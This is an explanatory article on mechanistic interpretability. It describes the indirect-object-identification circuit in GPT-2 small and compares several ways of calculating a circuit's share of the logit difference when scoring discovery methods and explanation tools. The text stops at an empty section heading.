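# Automatic circuit discovery and the use of predefined circuits to judge explanations

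## What is a circuit, and which hand-identified circuit became the standard reference?

A circuit is the small part of a neural network that does a particular task. Automatic circuit discovery methods search for circuits, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. People found the early circuits in language models by hand, and researchers now use some of them to score both automatic methods and tools meant to explain a model's output, by comparing the results with what people found. The circuit used most often for this is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it covers one narrow kind of sentence.

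### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector starts as an embedding that encodes only the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. Components read from the stream and write to it by addition, so a late component can read what a much earlier one wrote, provided nothing in between has cancelled it.

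The components that do the writing are attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, the head forms a query and compares it with a key from every position up to and including that one. This gives a set of weights that add up to one, and the head writes a mix of the values at those positions, in those proportions, to the current position. Researchers say that a head attends to the positions with large weights. An MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and then its number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

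Any component can take input from any earlier one, so the model can be treated as a graph. The components are its nodes, and an edge runs from one component to another wherever the output of the first feeds the second. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the discovery algorithm ACDC, points out that a node can be a whole head, the query, key or value part of a head, or a head at one token position. At the level of detail chosen in that paper, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges together supposedly carry out a particular task.

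### The logit difference

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the task of predicting this word indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it because it has linguistic meaning and a simple rule solves it: of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause.

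The usual measure of success on such a prompt is the logit difference:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of $d$ makes "Mary" $e^d$ times as probable as "John". A difference of zero means the two names are equally probable, and a negative difference means the wrong name is more probable.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives. It ignores components that raise both names' scores equally, such as those that make any name likely at this point in the sentence. It changes smoothly, so it picks up small contributions, whereas accuracy changes only when the top answer flips. It is also nearly additive, because the final residual stream is a sum and each component adds its own amount to the difference, apart from the rescaling done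 by layer normalisation. However, they note that the difference can grow either because "Mary" gains or because "John" loses. An intervention that damages the model and pushes a confident wrong answer back towards a guess can therefore look like an improvement.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers use ablation. They replace a component's output with something uninformative, run the rest of the model, and record the change in the logit difference. The replacement can be zero, but zero is an arbitrary value inside a network because later components may rely on the average level of an earlier one's output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share. Resampled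 ablation uses the component's output on a single other prompt.

Activation patching means copying a component's output from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. On one of the prompts, called the clean prompt, the model shows the behaviour of interest. The other, the corrupted prompt, is similar but lacks some feature. For example, in the corrupted prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", no name repeats, so neither Alice nor Bob is the obvious answer.

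Copying can go in either direction. Putting corrupted outputs into the clean run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and equate it with resampled ablation. Putting clean outputs into the corrupted run, or denoising, shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. The two methods can identify different components. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if both A and B feed it properly. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies them all. Denoising A or B alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising identifies only C. Now suppose C needs just one of A and B. Noising either one alone does nothing, because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism.

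The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt uses new names but repeats them in the same pattern, patching will show where the model represents the names but miss the heads that detect the repetition.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling the gaps with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since much of the rest went to words other than the two names. The logit difference does not include those words.

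Later runs qualify Wang and colleagues' near-perfect 99.3%, which is based on comparing only two names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found 884 errors in a new test set of 100,000 prompts, close to the original rate. But *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, which ran about nine million prompts covering every combination of the original names in half of the templates' name orders, found a sizeable set of names on which the model fails, including "Lisa". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts accuracy at roughly 80%, with 79.7% in its own run.

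The circuit they proposed has 26 heads in seven classes. The table gives the job of each class on the Mary and John prompt.

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John", which signals the repeat by another route |
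| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers stop working, then mostly take over |

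Together these heads carry out a rule in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, a narrower kind of activation patching. Ordinary patching of a head affects everything downstream of it, while path patching replaces the head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct one from the head to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. Wang and colleagues took the replacement values from prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, which they called the ABC distribution.

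They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

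Next came the question of why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries picked out the four S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John". By feeding in outputs from prompts with altered names or altered word order, they separated two signals in what these heads write. One carries the position of the first "John" and the other the name itself. With $S_{pos}$ and $S_{tok}$ equal to 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one (and $S_{tok}$ equal to 0 for an unrelated name), the logit difference came out close to

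$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Position thus matters more than twice as much as the name. The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John" themselves, so they must get its position from elsewhere, and patching into their values led to two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. One more step back, through the keys of the induction heads, led to the previous token heads. The remaining three heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, surfaced in a side experiment on the S-inhibition heads' keys. Their attention patterns are less clean, and Wang and colleagues labelled them "fuzzy".

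Most classes of head have several members, so the researchers ablated all three name movers together to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the first path-patching experiment on the ablated model, heads that had barely mattered before now produced the answer, and the two negative heads reduced the logit difference less; 10.7 even increased it. The researchers kept eight of the newly important heads, using a 2% effect cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Four behave like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends mainly to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and pushes the model away from predicting that name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but did not test this. Other researchers have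 since measured interactions of this kind, which make the effect of a single head a poor guide to what the whole circuit does.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating every head outside it, using averages over the ABC prompts taken separately for each template. Averages over the IOI prompts would have leaked part of the solution, because a name repeats in every IOI prompt and that fact would have survived the averaging. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally, and $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model $M$.

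Faithfulness is the gap between the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap in logit difference was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so people usually say the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. That figure is specific to this ablation and these prompts, and other ways of measuring give different percentages.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out spare parts. Imagine a model with two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will see perfect faithfulness and have half the mechanism missing. Completeness is the remedy: circuit and model should still match after the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

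$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where the backslash means "without". In the imaginary case, let $K$ be the circuit that the researcher found. The proposed circuit now contains nothing, the model carries on with its second copy, and the gap is large. Nobody can try every subset, since 26 heads have some 67 million of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. Then the researchers ran a greedy search, which built $K$ up one head at a time to make the gap as big as possible, and it reached 3.09. That is also 87% of the original logit difference, by coincidence, but here it measures a failure. On the worst subsets, circuit and model differ by nearly the whole effect under study. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

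Minimality, the third criterion, works against padding. For each head $v$ in the circuit there should be some subset $K$ of the other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, so that taking out $v$ as well makes a difference. All 26 heads cleared a bar of 1% of the original logit difference, though some only just: for 9.0 and 11.9 the change was from 0.45 to 0.41.

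A comparison in the same work shows that faithfulness alone settles little. Wang and colleagues scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative heads, the backup heads and the three fuzzy ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that a circuit that omits the components working against the answer can seem to recover all of the performance while also omitting many that work for it. On the completeness test, the naive circuit did clearly worse than the full one with random subsets and whole classes, but both failed about equally badly under the greedy search.

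Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what produces the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads, or exactly what the position and name signals consist of. They had also seen induction heads supply a position signal, which differs from the function other researchers had described for such heads, but had not investigated how. The largest gap concerns the MLPs. Their experiments left all MLPs, layer normalisations and embeddings untouched, so the "circuit alone" always ran with every MLP intact. When they ablated every MLP except the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model preferred the wrong name. The 87% therefore measures how well the chosen attention heads perform when these other components are intact.

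They also tested whether the circuit could predict the model's failures. If the model picks "Mary" because that name does not repeat, then inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" should confuse it. With such a sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that anyone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

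### Why this circuit became the usual test case

The IOI circuit became the standard reference partly because it came early. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the earlier transformer framework, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model" in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with three of the researchers. *Interpretability in the Wild* appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and its abstract there gives 28 heads, not 26. IOI is also the worked example in a tutorial for TransformerLens, a widely used code library for looking inside language models, so newcomers to the field tend to meet it early.

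The task is also convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* notes that the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing literature to compare against. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, add that the popular gradient-based discovery methods need matched clean and corrupted prompts, which are already available for IOI but which researchers must otherwise construct. They think this bottleneck has largely confined circuit discovery to a few canonical tasks. Their own software library is consistent with this, since seven of its thirteen discovery algorithms have so far been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

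Later papers kept using IOI. *IBCircuit* (2026) runs its experiments on IOI and one other task because earlier circuits exist for both. *Beyond Patching* (2026) covers eleven interpretability tasks and uses IOI to study how many paraphrases are enough, with 15 paraphrases of each IOI prompt and five for the other tasks. Papers also began to treat the circuit as more authoritative. *Beyond Components* (2025) says IOI has a "clear ground truth", which is true of the task, since the right answer is "Mary". *S^3martCirc* (2026) applies the phrase to the 26 heads, treats them as a "reliable reference", and scores a method well if it recovers a large share of them. That is a much stronger claim, and Wang and colleagues' own completeness test does not support it. Conmy and colleagues, who scored ACDC against published circuits in 2023, warned that people had put these circuits together and had probably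 included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones, which limits what the scores can show.

Two other hand-identified circuits regularly appear alongside IOI. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how the same small model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They subtracted the total probability on invalid years from the total on valid ones, which gave the full model a score of 81.7%. The circuit consists of seven attention heads, which pick up the start year, and the last four MLPs, which raise the probability of later years. When the circuit received the normal sentence and the rest of the model received one whose start year ended in 01, the score was 72.7%, just under 90% of the original. Swapping the two inputs lowered it to −36.6%. Unlike the IOI circuit, this one includes MLPs,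 and they have the central role.

The docstring circuit comes from another model, a four-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs. It predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Heimersheim and Jett Janiak traced it to eight main heads in 2023, and Conmy and colleagues used it as one of their reference circuits. A code library now includes it as *Docstring official*. The library's programmer notes that the original description left some token positions unspecified, and that the library's version includes every position within a certain range in those cases.

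## How is a circuit's share of the logit difference calculated?

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit measures how well the circuit performs when it runs alone. A "share of the logit difference" can also mean how much the circuit's heads write directly to the output, how much they restore in total when a researcher patches them in one at a time, or how much the model loses without them. The same heads can score 100% on one of these measures and 0% on another.

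An invented model with four parts shows how this happens. On a prompt like the one about Mary and John, its logit difference is 3:

$$3 = \underbrace{1}_{\text{rest}} + \underbrace{3}_{A} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{N} + \underbrace{0}_{B}$$

Head A is the main head and pushes the output towards "Mary". Head N is a negative head: it reads what A writes and writes back a third of it with the sign reversed. Head B is a backup head, which writes nothing while A is working. The remaining 1 comes from the rest of the model, which the three heads do not influence. If a researcher ablates A by setting its output to zero, N has nothing from A to reverse and writes 0, while B writes 2. The logit difference is then 1 + 0 + 0 + 2, which is still 3.

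### Direct logit attribution

To get a token's logit, the model normalises the final residual stream, the sum of what every component has written, and takes its dot product with the token's output vector, also known as its unembedding vector. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is therefore a dot product with the difference between their two output vectors, $d = W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}]$. If head $h$ writes the vector $v_h$ at the last token, its direct contribution and the circuit's share are

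$$\text{direct}_h = \frac{\langle v_h, d\rangle}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{share}(C) = \frac{\sum_{h \in C} \text{direct}_h}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $LD_{\text{clean}}$ is the full model's logit difference on the clean prompt and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final layer normalisation divides the stream. (The other steps of the normalisation can go into $d$.) Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, researchers hold it at its value from the ordinary run. The contributions of all components, including MLPs and embeddings, then add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant.

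This calculation measures how much of the final logit difference the circuit's heads contributed directly. It needs only one run of the model and no interventions. In the toy model, the circuit {A} has a share of 3/3, or 100%. Adding N lowers the share to 2/3, or 67%, even though N does take part in the computation.

Heads that affect the logit difference only through other heads get no credit. Of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, 13 are duplicate token, previous token, induction or S-inhibition heads, whose role is to influence later heads. Suppose the toy model had another head that determined where A attends. This head's direct contribution would be zero, even though A would write nothing without it.

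Holding $\sigma$ fixed is an approximation when the aim is to predict what an intervention would do. Wang and colleagues note that their projections onto the names' output vectors were not properly scaled for this reason. They tried to approximate the normalisation, found it complicated, and got similar correlations either way. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that removing components shrinks the final stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow. A single token's logit can then be misleading, so Oskin measures the gap between the target token's logit and that of the highest-scoring other token. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves this gap unchanged, but the gap still grows when $\sigma$ shrinks. If $\sigma$ falls by 10% and nothing else changes, the gap grows by 11%.

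A larger problem is that removing components changes what the remaining ones output. Oskin trained a new model with GPT-2 small's architecture and removed the components with the largest direct contributions. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those contributions. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) state formally in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that attributions predict the effect of an intervention well if the mismatch between their sum and the real effect is small. The additive residual stream does not guarantee that it is small. They use direct attribution to shortlist heads, then test those heads with interventions.

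Direct attribution also assumes that what a head writes stays in the stream until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) describe a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in layer 2 together remove about 91% of what head 0.2 writes. Direct attribution still assigns head 0.2 its full contribution, and assigns the erasing heads an opposite one that cancels about 61% of it on average. The researchers wrote four prompts on which head 0.2 seemed to favour the right word, such as "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Its attributed contribution stayed the same when they fed it unrelated text, so the contribution did not depend on the prompt. The same test greatly changed the contributions of the heads with the highest attributions. The researchers recommend testing on prompts with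 different right answers, since averaging can cancel such spurious results, and using activation patching as well. Their evidence covers one head in one small model. IOI prompts offer some protection because each name is sometimes the right answer and sometimes the wrong one.

Direct contribution scores can also identify a group of heads that matters without identifying which individual heads matter. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that retrieve information from long texts. They scored each head by projecting its output onto the answer token's output vector and comparing the contributions from the relevant passage with those from elsewhere. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the model's score on a retrieval test from 0.401 to zero. However, the top ten heads by this method and the top ten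 by activation patching had only two heads in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat their heads as collectively important.

### Summed patching effects

Activation patching does give credit to heads that act through others. In the denoising direction, a head's effect is the part of the gap between the two prompts that its clean output closes:

$$\text{effect}_h = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}(h)} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{share}(C) = \sum_{h \in C} \text{effect}_h$$

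Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, uses this formula to choose heads for an explanation tool. Each term measures how much of the logit difference one head can restore by itself. The sum is harder to interpret because the heads were not patched at the same time.

Suppose the toy model's corrupted prompt swaps the names, so that every part writes the opposite of its clean value. The rest writes −1, A writes −3, N writes +1 and B writes 0, for a total of −3. Copying A's clean output into this run also flips N to −1, because N's output depends on A's. The total becomes −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so A's effect is (1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 67%. Copying in only N's clean output gives −1 − 3 − 1 = −5, an effect of −33%. The two effects sum to 33%, but patching both heads at once gives 67%. The sum counts N's contribution twice,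 because restoring A already restores N.

Adding up the scores of components patched one at a time can overstate or understate their joint effect. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a late component's clean output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. If one head feeds another and the second produces the whole answer, patching either one restores the full logit difference, so each scores 100% and the scores sum to 200%. If a later component instead needs both of two heads, patching either one alone restores nothing, and the scores sum to zero. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) make the general point for edges that the effect of corrupting two together is not the sum of their separate effects.

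### Running the circuit alone

The third calculation avoids adding anything up. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the model once and compares the logit differences. With $F(C)$ and $F(M)$ as the average logit differences of the circuit and the full model, as before, and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything ablated, two versions are in use:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

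The 87% for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio of logit differences. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also uses a plain ratio, but of probabilities. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) subtracts the corrupted run's score from both the numerator and the denominator.

Both versions test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. In the toy model, with everything else set to zero, {A} scores 3/3, or 100%, and {A, N} scores 67%. {A, B} also scores 100%, because B contributes nothing while A is working. The calculation therefore cannot reveal that B exists, which is the weakness Wang and colleagues' completeness test was meant to expose.

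The score also depends on the values that replace the ablated parts' outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that a circuit can score better because it happens to suit those values, not because it is closer to the mechanism in the intact model. Leaving some components outside the circuit running can also change the score. If the rest of the toy model keeps running, as the MLPs did in the IOI test, {A} scores (1 + 3)/3, or 133%.

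### Removing the circuit

The last calculation ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running:

$$\text{share}(C) = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{ablated}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

This measures how much of the behaviour the model loses without these heads. Mahale calls this measure comprehensiveness. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* again divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Sparse Transformer* reports the ratio without subtracting it from 1 and calls it completeness, so a perfect score is 0. The IOI work uses "completeness" for a different quantity.

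Removing A from the toy model leaves the logit difference unchanged because B compensates, so {A} scores 0%. The IOI circuit behaves similarly, and its three name movers together score only 5%. A low score can therefore mean either that the heads do nothing or that other heads can replace them. A high score is also ambiguous, because the ablation may have broken something the model needs for any answer. Li and colleagues therefore also run a patching test to check that changing the same heads can move the output in a controlled way.

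The table puts the toy model's results side by side. "Alone" means with everything else set to zero.

| Circuit | Direct attribution | Summed patching | Alone | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 100% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| {A, N} | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| {A, N, B} | 67% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| All four parts | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The circuit with all three heads scores lower than {A} on direct attribution, summed patching and running the circuit alone. Including B raises the score only under removal, and including N doesn't raise it under any method.

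### Shares above 100% and below zero

None of the four calculations keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A circuit can exceed 100% by leaving out the negative heads. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the full model. The task was to continue garden-path sentences, whose openings invite a wrong reading. On another type of garden-path sentence, the faithfulness was 0.20.

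The meaning of a negative share depends on the formula. With the plain ratio for a circuit run alone, it means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. With a baseline subtracted, it means that the circuit's logit difference is lower than the baseline's. With removal, it means that the model's logit difference is higher without the circuit. For example, removing N from the toy model raises the logit difference to 4, so N scores 1 − 4/3, or −33%. Removal scores exceed 100% when the damaged model gives the wrong name the higher logit. Ablating every MLP except the first in GPT-2 small left a logit difference of −1.1, a removal share of 131%.

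Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use the logit difference to guide automatic discovery. In one run of a modified early version of ACDC, the logit difference of the partial circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the full model. If the algorithm is set to match the full model's value, it removes a helpful component when the current value is too high and keeps the same component when it is too low, so the result depends on the order in which it tests components. Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero for a perfect match and never negative. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence also picks up changes in the output unrelated to the task.

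Researchers who want a tidy range sometimes cap the score. Wu and Barez use

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where $L$ is the performance score, $M$ the model on the original question, $M'$ the model on the corrupted one and $C$ the circuit. A perfect match scores 1, and any error at least as big as the gap between the two questions scores 0. Their examples come from multiple-choice questions about marketing that they gave to a small Llama model. On the usual uncapped formula, three circuits scored 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57. The 1.32 looks like more than full recovery, but the circuit did worse than the model (0.09 against 0.17). The model had done better on the corrupted question (0.39), so both the numerator and the denominator were negative.

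The capped scores for the three circuits are 0.00, 0.68 and 0.00. They are easier to compare, but they don't show which of the two circuits scoring 0.00 overshot and which fell short. Lowering every share above 100% to 100% is worse, because it turns an overshoot into a perfect score. Prompts with shares of 110%, 180% and 240% would all become 100%.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, keeps the two concerns apart by giving two scores. It measures faithfulness $f$, the share for a circuit run alone, over circuits $C_k$ that contain a growing proportion $k$ of the model's edges:

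$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards high performance, including overshoot. CMD measures the distance from the full model, so lower is better and overshoot counts as an error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its method on this benchmark. But CMD does not fully solve the problem of negative heads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method that correctly finds negative components will include them in its circuits, lowering $f$ and worsening CMD. Adding N to the toy circuit had the same effect.

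### The denominator

A circuit's percentage share also depends on the denominator. *Beyond Patching* treats the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences as the standard measure of signal size. On IOI prompts whose corrupted versions swap the names, this gap is about twice the clean logit difference. Mahale measured a logit difference of 3.36 on the clean prompts and −3.53 on the corrupted ones, a gap of 6.89. A change of one logit is therefore 30% of the clean difference but 15% of the gap.

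The formula also changes the share for a single run. If {A, N} runs alone in the toy model, with the other parts set to their corrupted values, the logit difference is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. The plain ratio is then 1/3, or 33%, while the ratio with the corrupted run as the baseline is (1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 67%.

Direct attribution also requires choosing which total to divide by, because negative contributions cancel positive ones. In the toy model, A's share is 100% of the net total of 3, 75% of the positive total of 4, or 60% of the absolute total of 5. Oskin measured how much this choice matters in the model with GPT-2 small's architecture, splitting it into 46,080 feed-forward neurons and attention channels. For a typical prediction, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net total, while reaching 90% of the positive total took 11,974 and 90% of the absolute total took 23,971.

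Oskin argues for dividing by the net total, saying that most of the cancelling contributions are housekeeping in the residual stream and not part of the answer. But this lets a running sum go far beyond 100%. The contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times the net total, so the positive ones must have been about 21 times the net total. Adding components from the largest down would take the share to roughly 2,100% before the negative ones brought it back down.

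An error of a given size changes the share more when the denominator is smaller. Li and colleagues gave the model Pythia-410M prompts made of repeated symbols and measured how much changing the symbol counts shifted its preference between two answers. The shift was 0.239 logits for one ordering of the symbols and 3.184 for another, so an error of 0.1 logits would be 42% of the first shift and 3% of the second.

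A circuit's share of the probability, as in *Sparse Transformer*, is not comparable with a share of the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Averaging over prompts

Most published shares cover many prompts, and there are two ways to combine them. Let $m_i$ be the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all the prompts and then divided. The alternative is to work out a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages, as *The Validation Gap* (2025) does in its study of how language models check arithmetic. The two are related, since

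$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,(c_i/m_i)}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The ratio of averages is an average of the per-prompt ratios, weighted by the size of the model's own logit difference on each prompt. The average of ratios weights all prompts equally, so a prompt on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the result.

If the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 0.5, the ratio of averages is 3.5/4.1, or 85%. The per-prompt ratios are 75% and 500%, which average 288%. A per-prompt ratio is also misleading when the model gets the prompt wrong, because the denominator is negative. If the model has −0.2 and the circuit −0.4, the ratio is 200%, even though the circuit favors the wrong answer more strongly than the model does.

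Miller and colleagues tried both methods on the IOI circuit, with the same ablation, and the average of ratios was substantially higher. Some prompts had shares in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of averages is less sensitive to such outliers, but a circuit that overshoots on half of the prompts and fails on the rest may still score close to 100%. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the spread and the worst cases as well as the average. *The Validation Gap* adds edges to a circuit until its average of ratios is between 99% and 101%, but individual prompts can still have shares far outside that range.

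## What do explanation tools report when they score a fixed circuit?

An explanation tool takes one of a model's outputs and produces a text or diagram meant to tell a person why the model gave it. Tools built on circuits often score their explanations, usually by combining the share of the logit difference that the named heads account for with the share that the model loses without them. Mahale's pipeline for the IOI task, which came out of a master's thesis, provides enough numbers to check how such scores behave. Six attention heads account for 61.4% of the logit difference, and explanations built on them have a sufficiency of 100%, a comprehensiveness of 22% and a combined F1 score of 36.0%.

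### Six heads with borrowed labels

Mahale made 50 prompts from 25 pairs of names and two templates, one about a drink at a store and one about a flower at a park. GPT-2 small got all 50 right. Mahale then patched each head's clean output into the run on a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, kept the six heads with the largest average effects, and used them as the circuit for every prompt. The descriptions of what each head does come from the circuit that Wang and colleagues published rather than from new experiments.

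| Head | Effect | Mahale's label | Label in the published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 17.4% | Name mover | Name mover |
| 8.10 | 12.3% | S-inhibition | S-inhibition |
| 7.3 | 10.3% | S-inhibition | S-inhibition |
| 10.6 | 8.9% | Backup name mover | Backup name mover |
| 9.6 | 6.3% | Name mover | Name mover |
| 10.0 | 6.2% | Backup name mover | Name mover |

Five of the six labels match. The sixth is wrong because head 10.0 is one of the three original name movers. The backup label for 10.6 matches but fits the new data poorly. A backup head should contribute little until the name movers stop working, yet 10.6 had a larger effect than two of the three name movers in Mahale's experiment, where nothing was ablated. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects on the output, whereas Mahale measured total effects on two templates, but it does suggest that a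 label from one experiment may not describe what a head does in another.

The six heads also leave out the first step of the published mechanism, detecting that "John" occurs twice, because they include no duplicate token, previous token or induction heads. The choice of corrupted prompt probably explains this. In both templates the indirect object comes first. An example in the documentation of Glassbox, a software toolkit by the same author, swaps the names throughout, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If the 50 prompts used the same swap, the second name is the repeated one in both the original and corrupted prompts, so the position signal does not differ and patching misses the heads that supply it. Wang and colleagues observed this effect. When they patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had other names in the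 same positions, the logit difference moved by less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. With altered positions, it moved by at least 88% of that drop.

Mahale describes the published circuit as ground truth for the evaluation, but no score compares the six heads with the 26. The published circuit supplies only the labels, which do not affect the scores, so the error about 10.0 did not change any score.

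### Where sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from

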